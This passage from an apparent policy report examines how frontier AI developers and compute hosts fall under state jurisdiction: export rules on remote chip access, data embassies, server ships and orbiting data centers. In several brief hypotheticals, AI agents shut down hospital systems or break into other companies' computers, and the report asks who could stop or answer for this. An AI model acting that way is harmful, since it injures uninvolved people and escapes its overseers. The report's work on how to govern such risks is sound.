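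The government has much less power over staff. Readers mentioned Mistral, the French developer founded by former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers, which has hired from American laboratories without objection from Washington. The essay's author agreed that employees could probably move abroad but thought they could not take enough technology, money or chips with them to keep the company's lead. This may underestimate them, since a few dozen senior researchers might remember most of what matters about a training method, and a foreign government could pay for the chips.

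The essay goes too far when it says that moving the technology would be illegal. As one reader noted, export rules did not seem to cover model weights. That gap would not help a company for long, because the June order to Anthropic showed that the Commerce Department can impose a license requirement on a particular model in an evening. The emergency powers act has a more serious gap, because it exempts "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 to block restrictions on TikTok, and a developer could argue that weights are information too, so the government would be safer using export controls.

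Redwood is also confident that the government would want to stop a departure. It expects a shock like that of the weapons maker Lockheed Martin moving to Canada, and notes that both parties want the United States to keep its lead in AI. A reader asked why the government then lets Nvidia sell chips to China and companies build data centers in the Middle East. The author accepted this as weak evidence of a more permissive attitude. However, chip sales earn money for American companies, and the government can stop them later. It can't easily bring back a company that has left.

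This reply is convincing for a sudden departure but less so for a slow one. A developer might lease servers in Canada one year and in Abu Dhabi the next while its London office gradually outgrew the one in San Francisco. None of these steps would look like an escape, and the US government might support some of them, as it has supported the campus in Abu Dhabi. Redwood expects a backlash against gradual moves too, and points out that the company would still depend on American banks and cloud providers. That dependence seems a better reason than the backlash to expect the company to stay.

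The company would also need a country to move to. Readers doubted that any country outside the United States, China and the European Union was both rich enough to host a frontier developer and independent enough to resist American pressure. Canada, for example, depends heavily on trade with the United States. The author replied that a company with near-human AI might make Canada more independent, which would give the US government another reason to object to the move.

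### Trump's threat to tax data centers abroad

On November 20, 2026, President Trump said that American companies would pay "a tremendous tax" if they built data centers in other countries, arguing that China would otherwise "take all of them". The Associated Press reports in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* that he gave no details of enforcement and hadn't yet told his own officials. Mollman (2026) reports in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* that he also promised to stop a project in Finland.

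Trump named no law that would let him do this. Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* points out that only Congress can constitutionally impose federal taxes, and Democrats will control both houses from January. Redwood's argument does not depend on a power to tax. It distinguishes export and financial restrictions from the tariffs that a court ruled against, on the grounds that tariffs are taxes. By the same reasoning, Trump could more easily stop companies from shipping chips to Finland than tax them for building there.

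The threat might also not apply to companies that rent data centers. EverWind, a Canadian energy company, plans to finance, build and own the Nova Scotia data center, with Anthropic as its tenant. The provincial premier's office told CityNews that stopping this would be like keeping American retailers out of Canadian shopping malls. It also cited Trump's threat of a 100% tariff on foreign films, which never took effect. As of November 24, Alberta was waiting for details, and no order or bill appears to have followed by the end of the month.

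Congress may also make domestic data centers more expensive. Democratic senators led by Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate Finance Committee in 2027, have drafted an excise tax on receipts from data center services. The draft would also end several tax breaks, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). Depending on how it treats foreign facilities, the draft could encourage building abroad, which Trump wants to punish.

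The threat supports Redwood's claim that the US government would resist losing a frontier company, since Trump objected even to companies that only wanted to put servers abroad. But he was trying to keep investment and computing power in the country and attached no safety conditions to either, so a government may work hard to keep a developer without requiring much of it on safety.

### Smaller developers and published weights

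Redwood's argument is much weaker for a small developer, because a few thousand chips may be all it needs. Suppose it gets 3,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can manage in training. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so in that time the chips would perform

3,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations.

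That is roughly the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a tenth of the threshold in the three US state laws. A shipment of chips that would be useless to a frontier company could therefore be enough to train a fairly capable model. The developer could also rent the chips abroad, and a team of 20 people might move without the federal government noticing.

Small companies also have more to gain from avoiding rules. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models. That would matter little to OpenAI, but a startup with a handful of European customers might prefer to give them up, because its loss from leaving Europe (L in the first chapter's notation) may be smaller than its compliance cost (C).

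These developers may be more like companies that sold crypto tokens than like shipowners. In July 2017 the US securities regulator warned that some tokens came under securities law. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) examines whether token sales then shifted to Europe, where the rules were often clearer or looser. Sellers could reach buyers anywhere over the internet, so moving was probably easy. A shift at that time would fit regulatory arbitrage, but it could have other causes. A small AI company that rents all its computing power could move almost as easily, although it would still need customers.

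Other governments also have less power to keep developers than the United States does. If Mistral wanted to leave Paris, France couldn't threaten to cut off the company's supply of advanced chips or its access to dollars. Mistral could move elsewhere in the EU with few legal obstacles, though it would still be subject to the AI Act.

A developer that publishes its weights doesn't need to move, since users abroad can run their copies under local law. Its home state can still punish the developer afterward or restrict its next model. But to prevent publication, the United States would have to act before the developer uploaded the files. It would also have little power over a Chinese developer that published a similar model.

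## Data centers abroad: the November 2026 US rule on remote access to chips

A company can train a model on rented chips in someone else's data center. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but for years Chinese companies could rent the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close this gap with a rule that covers American chips in foreign data centers. The rule gives Washington considerable power over companies that host AI models abroad, but BIS uses it to decide who gets access to computing and sets no requirements for how safely they use it.

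### Renting what they could not buy

In October 2023 BIS barred exporters from sending advanced chips to any country if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that this wording did not expressly cover a data center that kept the chips and sold only their computing power. BIS's advice of 2009 and 2014 left both online software and rented computing capacity outside export control, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

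Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. In January 2025 the chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said much of it was for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and other Chinese firms. Smugglers probably also took some chips into China, but a company that could rent chips abroad had less need to smuggle them.

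The Biden administration responded with the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes national quotas equivalent to roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which a country could double by giving the US government certain assurances. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, having announced in May 2025 that it would not.

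Congress next tried to address remote access with the Remote Access Security Act. The House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but it had not become law by November 18 (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first. BIS had supported the bill but issued its own rule without waiting for the Senate.

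### What needs a license

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS is still collecting comments. BIS released it on November 16, and it took effect on November 19. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. The rule covers the ordinary chips and servers that AI companies use, though it calls AI "super intelligence".

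A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows the center gives or will give restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", a measure of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The requirement is the same for a data center in Frankfurt as for one in Malaysia, and American cloud companies get no exemption for their foreign sites.

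Factories in Asia make most of these chips, but BIS claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Export rules normally exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content. The new rule removes that exemption when someone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use, so American chips stay covered even inside a foreign-built server.

The requirement can also apply long after delivery. Suppose a German data center buys 2,000 chips to serve carmakers and later rents 1,000 of them to a company in Shenzhen. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Germany, so the operator needs a license even though the chips have not moved, and even if it bought them secondhand.

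### How many chips make 12 million TPP

TPP stands for total processing performance. For a single chip,

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate rate × bit length.

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula counts this as two operations and measures the rate in trillions per second. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Nvidia's H100 can do about 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

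2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832.

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data center crosses the threshold of 12,000,000 when restricted companies have access to 758 H100s.

Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers. These figures are from National Law Review:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
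| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The threshold is low for a rule about frontier AI. At the training speed assumed in the previous chapter, 758 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days. They would need more than a year to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk and more than ten years to reach the one in the three US state laws. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive more than twice that much computing power each year without a license.

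BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites on a common network that share resources and workloads as one system. A Chinese company that rents 400 H100s in Kuala Lumpur and 400 in Jakarta from the same operator would exceed the threshold if the two sites were linked. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether an operator must also combine the capacity it rents to separate restricted customers. The threshold concerns access for "companies", in the plural, which suggests the operator must.

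### Who is behind the customer

The headquarters rule classifies a subsidiary by where its parent company is based, much as Britain's port ban covers Russian-owned ships under other flags. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese even if it has its own staff and signs its own contracts. The rule also covers customers' customers. If a London firm rents chips to train a model for a client in Shanghai, that computing power counts toward the threshold. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, it may also count if the London firm only provides models to a Chinese company. A data center might then have to ask an ordinary European developer who the customers for its chatbot are.

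BIS's *Know your customer guidance* lets exporters rely on what a customer tells them unless there is a red flag (a reason for suspicion). But under the November rule, a supplier should obtain information about the data center's own customer checks, including whether people or companies in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use until the doubt is resolved.

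BIS expects data centers to look for ownership ties that may not trigger the license requirement, such as a Chinese investor's 40% stake in a Singapore company with no foreign parent. It wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". A data center can check corporate registers, but it may be hard to spot someone in Dubai who rents chips and secretly resells the time to a Chinese developer. Katten advises operators to ban such resale in their contracts and to keep the right to audit and cut off customers.

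The rule exempts computing that a customer uses only for a commercial recommender system, if the supplier reports the arrangement. Such a system ranks or suggests products or content, as a social media feed does. A system that also writes text or generates video does not qualify.

### Operators with Chinese customers already

A data center that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must obtain a license, not just apply for one, within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to continue. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS has not explained what factors it will consider or what happens if an operator has applied but has no license by the deadline. An operator that only continues an old contract exports nothing and does not change how anyone uses its chips, and WilmerHale could not identify which prohibition such a license would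 lift.

The rule's stated sanction is that the operator may "face future export restrictions" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS can't easily seize the chips already in Malaysia, but it can stop the operator from buying more.

BIS also now interprets the 2023 words "for an entity" to cover chips in any data center where a restricted company uses more than half the computing power. Under this reading, some suppliers have been breaking the law for three years, and BIS encourages companies in violation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable. They are hard to reconcile with the advice of 2009 and 2014, or with BIS's support for a bill to give it power over remote access. A court might well accept the license requirement for new shipments, because BIS has long restricted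 exports by intended use, but reject an attempt to punish old rentals.

### Five countries and the American exemption

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS believes middlemen in these countries are more likely to divert chips to restricted buyers. It will consider each country's export controls and cooperation with Washington in licensing decisions. It also threatens import restrictions and tighter limits on chips for countries that tolerate evasion, which gives their governments a reason to supervise data centers themselves.

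Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent don't need this license, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports. Microsoft could therefore equip a data center in Malaysia with less delay than a Malaysian competitor could. National Law Review (2026) says the reports must include the parties, destination, product, quantity and computing power, among other details. None of these items concerns security at the site or the models that will run there. The exemption favors American cloud companies that build abroad, but a day after the rule took effect, President Trump threatened to tax them.

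### The power to cut off supply

In the first chapter's example, state D had little power over a developer that hosted its model there, because the developer could move to another host. The November rule makes moving less useful to restricted companies, because the next host will probably need American chips too. The rule binds the data center directly and its tenant only indirectly, so we have to work out what the data center would lose without its link to the United States.

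Suppose an operator in Malaysia rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company for $2 an hour each, or about $17.5 million a year. If it ended the contract and took six months to find other customers, it would lose nearly $9 million. It also plans to buy 5,000 newer chips, which it expects to earn a profit of $50 million a year. If BIS caught it keeping the contract and cut off its supply, it would lose a year of that profit. Even a one-in-five chance of that is an expected loss of $10 million, so the operator would do better to comply. These figures are invented, but the operator of a growing data center is likely to value future chips more than any one tenant.

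An operator has much less to fear if it already has all the chips it wants or can expand with Chinese ones. BIS has tried to make using Chinese chips risky. In May 2025 guidance, it warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

Sellers have even more reason to comply, because many have staff and assets in the United States and a civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction. But BIS will depend heavily on the records data centers keep on their own tenants. An operator knows how many chips each customer rents, so it can measure the computing power fairly well, but it knows much less about who ultimately benefits.

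### A license with no safety test

The rule requires the host to turn a customer away, limit the contract or get a license, but it does not require the developer to make its model safe. A careful laboratory in Beijing cannot rent 758 H100s unless its host has a license, while a reckless one in Paris could rent 100,000 without meeting any safety condition under the rule. The Beijing laboratory could also rent 700 chips without running any safety tests.

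BIS could attach safety conditions to its licenses. In January, a rule (Federal Register, 2026) let it approve some chip sales to China on condition that the buyer screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. A license for a data center could require the tenant to test its model for dangerous abilities and report accidents. But such conditions would cover only customers whose hosts need a license, and the American government may be more interested in slowing Chinese developers than in making their models safer.

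### Giving hosts a safety role

Customer checks for computing providers had a broader purpose in Egan and Heim's 2023 paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Banks have to verify who their customers are and report suspicious transactions, and the paper proposed that the US government require something similar of companies that rent out enough computing power to train a frontier model. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. The computing-power threshold would change with the technology so that ordinary customers were unaffected.

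They expected the scheme to alert officials to large training runs they might otherwise miss. It would also allow more precise controls than a ban on chip sales, because a provider can limit how much a customer rents and suspend access at any time, while a seller can't easily recall a chip. The power to suspend access is also the best argument for giving hosts safety duties. If a developer's agents start breaking into other companies' computers during training, the host can stop the run within minutes, even if the developer is abroad and doesn't respond.

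The Commerce Department proposed part of this scheme in January 2024. American cloud companies would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities and report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal rested partly on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the department does not appear to have finalized it. BIS kept the idea of customer checks for export control. Its May 2025 guidance made training models for companies in China or other arms-embargoed countries a red flag for possible military use. The November rule gives suppliers and foreign data centers strong reasons to check their customers, but the checks are meant to find restricted companies, not dangerous training runs.

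Customers may reasonably object that these checks threaten their privacy. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to companies that compete with their own AI products, and no developer wants a rival to inspect its training data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that providers already have billing records and technical data that can reveal large training runs without exposing their content. These records would be enough to identify a developer that needs supervision, but they would not show whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, so the provider would also need the results of an outside evaluation or an instruction from a regulator.

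Checks can also drive customers to providers that don't perform them. The 2024 proposal had this weakness because it covered American cloud companies and their resellers, so a foreign customer could turn to a foreign competitor. The November rule covers chips in any foreign country but not those in the United States, because those haven't been exported. This rule wouldn't stop a Chinese company from leaving a data center in Malaysia and renting the same kind of chips in Virginia. Patel said in 2025 that ByteDance was already a top customer of Oracle and Google. A safety duty for hosts would need to cover data centers both in the United States and abroad.

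A customer could instead split its work among providers. A Chinese developer could, for example, rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected data centers. Each data center would provide about 11.1 million TPP, just under the threshold, but together the 3,500 chips could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, enough to cross the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Training one model this way is difficult because the chips normally have to exchange results constantly. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described a method called DiLoCo that lets separate groups of chips work through hundreds of steps between exchanges, but they tested it on models far smaller than frontier ones. If the developer connected the five sites with its own software, BIS might argue that the sites had become linked, though their operators might not know about one another. Running a finished model across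 several sites is much easier, since different sites can answer different users.

Banks face a similar problem. They must report cash transactions above $10,000, and American law makes it a crime to split a deposit to avoid the report. Hosts could report large customers to one office, which would add up their rentals and investigate customers just under the limit. That would probably catch most splitting by companies that use their own names, but the office would also hold a detailed record of who was training what, and would have to protect it as carefully as any developer protects its models.

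### Frontier models on foreign soil

Developers that run a frontier model abroad also have to protect it from theft. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Employees or intruders with physical access to the servers have more ways to attack them than remote hackers do. The host state's intelligence service may be able to send officers into the building or pressure local staff.

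A data center's neighbors can also be a concern. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research organization RAND, said on ChinaTalk that the Malaysian company YTL had announced projects with both Nvidia and the Chinese data center company GDS, and that GDS operated across the street from the Nvidia cluster. A developer choosing a site for unreleased weights would want to know who shares the site's power supply, network cables and contractors, though GDS's location is not evidence of spying.

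Earlier American rules did more to address such risks. In 2024 BIS created a program that let approved foreign data centers obtain chips more easily. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), applicants might have to give details of their customers and security measures, and the host government had to assure Washington that the technology would be safe. A later condition, which CustomsMobile reproduces, barred certain approved companies from placing more than 25% of their AI computing power in countries outside a favored list. The November rule removes the program and its conditions, along with the Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights.

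The November rule sets no security standard for data centers that hold American frontier models, but BIS can still set security conditions when it licenses chips. Most applications for the United Arab Emirates, where the Stargate cluster is under construction, get a presumption of approval, and some approved companies there need no license. Because BIS approves companies one by one, officials can ask each about guards, staff and network security.

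Laws that apply to the developer can partly fill this gap. The security duties in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply even if the developer rents its servers in Abu Dhabi. The developer can meet them by keeping its most dangerous models at home or by using chips that keep weights encrypted while the model runs. It can also write access rules for local staff into the lease, but these will not stop the host government from entering the building.

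## Servers under another state's law, at sea and in orbit

A government can normally send officers into any data center on its territory. A customer who wants to avoid this can ask the government to promise to stay out, or can put the servers outside any state's territory. Estonia obtained such a promise from Luxembourg, and Saudi Arabia has proposed offering a similar one to foreign states and cloud companies. In 2000, a start-up called HavenCo tried to put servers beyond the reach of governments by hosting them on an old fort in the North Sea. SpaceX now has permission to put up to a million data center satellites in orbit.

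### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

Estonia's government relies heavily on digital records and wanted copies abroad that would survive a cyberattack or an occupation. It tested Microsoft's cloud in 2014 but wanted more control, according to Euronews (2019). In June 2017 it signed an agreement to keep the copies in a Luxembourg data center, and it pays €200,000 to €300,000 a year for this. Monaco opened a similar site there in 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

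People often call such a site a data embassy. The agreement gives Estonia less than Siim Sikkut, then its chief information officer, claimed when he told Euronews that "it's our territory, our jurisdiction". Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi No 7185* (2017), the bill that put the agreement before Luxembourg's parliament, explains that the center is not legally an embassy and that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not apply to it. International and EU law govern the agreement, Luxembourg's law fills the gaps, and the text never mentions Estonian law.

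Estonia gets protection from interference. Luxembourg's police and judges may not enter the rooms without Estonia's approval, and they may not search them or seize anything in them. Estonia's equipment is immune from legal process, and its data count as state archives. Luxembourg may not censor or restrict the site's communications, and must guard the rooms as well as it guards its own.

Luxembourg, as host, keeps some powers. It may enter the rooms during a fire or another emergency that requires immediate protective measures, because the agreement presumes Estonia's approval in those cases. The agreement gives no immunity to people, so Luxembourg could arrest an Estonian technician outside the rooms for a crime committed inside. Either country can end the arrangement with 24 months' notice, but even then Luxembourg may hand the data only to Estonia.

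Suppose Estonia ran a frontier model in these rooms, and an agent built on it began shutting down a hospital's computers in Luxembourg City. Luxembourg could complain that Estonia was using the rooms for something outside the agreement's purpose, but if Estonia disagreed, arbitration could take months just to begin. Luxembourg could act faster by cutting the network cable, though this would probably breach the ban on restricting communications. Its best argument would be that the attack was an emergency. The emergency clause is not limited to physical emergencies, but Estonia could reply that it is about dangers inside the building.

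A private developer could not get this immunity by renting a rack from the same provider, because the immunity covers only equipment that Estonia owns and data that Estonia itself stores.

### Saudi Arabia's three kinds of hub

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would extend the idea to private companies. The country's Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST) published the draft for comment in April 2025. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes the draft's data embassies as private data centers that host a foreign entity's data and services under a foreign country's law. According to CST's announcement (2025), one kind of hub is for foreign countries and two are for large AI and cloud companies with global customers.

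- Private hub: a foreign state keeps its own data and services there under its own law, by agreement with Saudi Arabia. This is the closest to Estonia's arrangement.
- Extended hub: a company runs the center and serves its customers under the law of a foreign state that has an agreement with Saudi Arabia.
- Virtual hub: a cloud company runs a data center in Saudi Arabia, but its customers' content comes under the law of a designated foreign state. Saudi courts would help to carry out that state's orders.

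The draft had not become law by May 2026, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. CMS also notes that the draft does not regulate AI, despite its title.

Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* (2025) reports that Saudi Arabia's Council of Ministers could end any arrangement on grounds of the kingdom's safety, national security or sovereignty. The hub's privileges would then continue for an agreed period or for up to 120 days, depending on its type. The 120-day limit is much shorter than Luxembourg's 24 months, but long enough to finish the 100-day training run used as an example in earlier chapters.

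### Who would inspect a model in a hub

Suppose a San Francisco developer trains a model in an extended hub in Saudi Arabia under American law. Saudi inspectors could physically enter, but Saudi Arabia would have agreed not to apply its law to what the hub holds. American inspectors could enter only if the agreement between the two governments allowed it, and without a general federal safety law they would have little to enforce. Unless the governments named an inspector in their agreement, probably nobody would inspect the model on site.

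The draft is also mainly about data, and a law about data does not necessarily settle who is responsible for what a model does. Bird & Bird's *KSA* (2025) explains that data in the hubs would be subject to the law of its country of origin. A court could use that rule to decide who may demand a copy of the weights, but it is less clear which country's law would apply if an agent running on them hacked a bank in Riyadh. Saudi Arabia would presumably insist on its own criminal law, and it is hard to imagine a host country agreeing to anything else.

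The hosting link is therefore weak in three of the four ways that matter here. A hub imposes no safety duty on the developer, nobody is clearly responsible for checking the model, and the developer can move to another host. Saudi Arabia has some reach, because it controls the electricity and can end the arrangement. The developer's other ties are much stronger, because its seat in San Francisco, its European customers and the hub's need for American chips still give other governments power over it.

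### Servers on ships and platforms

No treaty has special rules for servers at sea, so jurisdiction over them depends on what the server stands on and how far it is from the coast. Unlike a data embassy, which needs a host state's agreement, a server at sea may need only a flag.

| Location | Server on a ship | Server on a fixed platform |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles from the coast | Mainly the coastal state, with limits for a ship that is only passing through | Coastal state |
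| Exclusive economic zone, up to 200 nautical miles | Mainly the flag state | Coastal state |
| High seas | Flag state | Unsettled; probably the state that authorized the platform, or the home states of its owner and staff |

A ship's registration remains valid even if its genuine link to the flag state is weak, so a developer could register a ship in a state with no AI law and run its servers on board. The flag state's duties concern the ship and its crew and do not extend to the models running on those servers.

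A developer would find it harder to avoid a state's law on a platform than on a ship. Article 60 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the coastal state exclusive jurisdiction over artificial islands and commercial installations in its economic zone, including the power to apply its safety laws. Article 80 extends this to platforms on the continental shelf, which in places reaches beyond 200 nautical miles. Britain could thus require a license for a data center on a platform 100 nautical miles off Scotland, although it could not simply apply the same rule to a foreign ship sailing past.

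It is unclear whether a barge full of servers that stays in one place for years is a ship or an installation, because the convention defines neither term. The owner would call it a ship, so that the flag state's law applied, while the coastal state would argue that it is an installation because it doesn't move. The coastal state would have a stronger argument if the barge took its power from wind or waves, because the convention gives coastal states sovereign rights over energy production in their economic zones.

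Server ships have a precedent in the pirate radio stations that broadcast to Britain and its neighbors in the 1960s from ships and old forts outside territorial waters. Article 109 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea now lets any state that can receive an unauthorized broadcast from the high seas prosecute the people responsible, board the ship and seize the equipment. This rule is unusually strong because it gives the affected state a power of arrest as well as a power to make rules. But it covers only radio and television broadcasts intended for the general public, so it would not cover an AI model that answers individual users over the internet. Governments would need a new treaty to treat a server ship the same way.

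### HavenCo's failure on Sealand

The best-known attempt to put servers beyond the law began with one of those radio pirates. In the 1960s, Roy Bates occupied a wartime anti-aircraft fort seven miles off the English coast and declared it the Principality of Sealand. A British court acquitted him of firearms offenses in 1968 because the fort stood outside Britain's territorial waters, which then extended three miles. Grimmelmann (2012) explains in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* that the court decided only that Parliament had not extended the Firearms Act that far, though Bates's supporters took the ruling as recognition of Sealand's independence. Britain widened its territorial waters to 12 miles in 1987, which put the fort inside them.

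In 2000 a group of American entrepreneurs moved servers onto the fort and launched HavenCo. They planned to host material that was illegal elsewhere, such as online gambling and company records that no court could reach, but not spam or child pornography. They projected that revenue could reach $65 million by the end of the third year.

HavenCo ended up with about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. Its hosting cost roughly ten times as much as hosting on land. The fiber-optic cable to England came late, and the company that provided service over it then went bankrupt, causing a two-month outage. The backup satellite link carried 128 kilobits a second. At that speed, the two-terabyte model in the previous chapter would take about four years to upload. At 100 megabits a second, it would take less than two days, so bandwidth is no longer much of an obstacle to moving a finished model.

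HavenCo's bigger problem was that it protected only the data. A company that kept its files on Sealand still had executives, customers and bank accounts elsewhere, and a court there could order it to produce the files or jail its managers for contempt. Gambling sites had to set up companies in the countries where they took payments, and they usually bought hosting there too. Ryan Lackey, one of HavenCo's founders, concluded, "Sovereignty alone has little value without commercial support from banks, etc." Other potential customers didn't need Sealand. The Tibetan government in exile, the only customer HavenCo publicly confirmed, later used an ordinary hosting company in Arkansas.

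HavenCo also had no protection from Sealand itself. In 2002 the Bates family rejected a plan to stream films from the fort, fearing that the United States would push Britain to act against them. In November the family took over the company under an agreement. Lackey says the family broke it within days, but Bates's son Michael disputes his account. Sealand had no independent court to hear the dispute, and HavenCo's purpose had been to avoid courts elsewhere. Its website went offline in 2008.

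HavenCo failed without Britain having to raid the fort. Grimmelmann argues that the cause was too little law, because HavenCo depended on Sealand's promises and no institution could enforce them. That explains how the founders lost control, but the shortage of customers seems to be the more basic cause. HavenCo was struggling to cover its costs before the family took over, and gambling sites would have been just as dependent on banks if Sealand had kept its promises.

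A frontier developer would depend on the mainland even more than HavenCo did. It would need thousands of new chips, a great deal of electricity, a staff of engineers, and customers to pay for them. A server ship could shelter a small group that wanted to run a copied model and didn't care about income. Even that group would have to return to port or have supplies brought out, and its members' home countries could still prosecute them.

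### Which state controls a satellite

Lackey told *Wired* magazine in 2000 that HavenCo would one day have servers on satellites. Orbit is a less promising haven than a sea fort, because governments divided responsibility for it long before private companies wanted to put data centers there. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids any state to claim territory in space but ties every satellite to a state.

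Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it while it is in space. Article VI makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. The companies' activities require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State". This duty to supervise is stronger than any duty a state of incorporation has toward an ordinary company, and a one-time license is not enough to meet it.

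The treaty does not define the "appropriate" state. When an American company launches its satellite from Texas, the appropriate state is plainly the United States. If a developer in Nairobi rents computing time on that satellite, Kenya might also have to supervise what the developer does with it. But renting a server might not count as a space activity, just as making a satellite phone call does not.

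Article VIII also permits a state to apply its law to a satellite, but it doesn't make any particular law apply automatically. In 1990, Congress extended American patent law to inventions used on American space objects. A safety law whose duties depended on where the servers were might need a similar clause.

The 1975 Registration Convention requires a launching state to register each space object and send the United Nations the state's name, a registration number, the date and place of launch, the basic orbit and the object's general function. "Data processing" would probably be enough to describe the function of an orbiting server. The entry identifies who is responsible for the object but includes no information about how safely they operate it.

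Changing a satellite's registration is much harder than changing a ship's flag. Only a launching state may register a satellite, meaning a state that launches it, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. Later selling the satellite to a company in Bermuda does not change which states qualify. An operator can still look for a lenient state before launch. In 2021 Rwanda filed for radio frequencies for more than 300,000 satellites on behalf of a start-up whose founder is American. But if those satellites went up from Texas, the United States would be permanently responsible for them as a launching state, whatever Rwanda's registry recorded, whereas a country that builds a ship has no such lasting responsibility for it.

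### Whether a model's output counts as damage

The Liability Convention of 1972 also requires a launching state to pay for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if nobody was careless. For damage to another object in space, the victim has to prove fault. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay Canada C$3 million after a nuclear-powered satellite scattered radioactive debris over the Canadian north.

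The convention defines damage as loss of life, personal injury or other harm to health, or loss of or damage to property. A claim over a model's output would have to fit that definition and also show that the space object caused the damage. The results differ a good deal from case to case:

| Hypothetical event | Is it damage? | Did the space object cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| A data center satellite falls on a warehouse | Yes | Yes |
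| A model steering the satellite flies it into another one | Yes | Yes, but the victim must prove fault |
| An agent running on the satellite shuts down a hospital's systems and a patient dies | Yes | Doubtful |
| An agent deletes a company's files | Only if data count as property | Doubtful |
| An agent reads confidential medical records | Probably not | Doubtful |

In the hospital case, the patient's family has some support in the text, which requires that the object "cause" the damage, with no mention of a collision. A space object includes its component parts, and a server bolted to a satellite is surely one of them. The family can also point out that the attack would not have happened without the server.

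The better argument is that a signal from a satellite is not enough to make the launching state liable. Governments accepted liability without fault because rockets and satellites can fall on people who have no way to protect themselves. An AI agent running on a satellite would be just as dangerous on a server in Ohio, where no treaty would make the United States pay. If a signal were enough, a launching state would also owe compensation whenever a criminal gave orders over a satellite phone and someone died. No tribunal has decided the point, but one would probably require a closer connection between the damage and the physical object.

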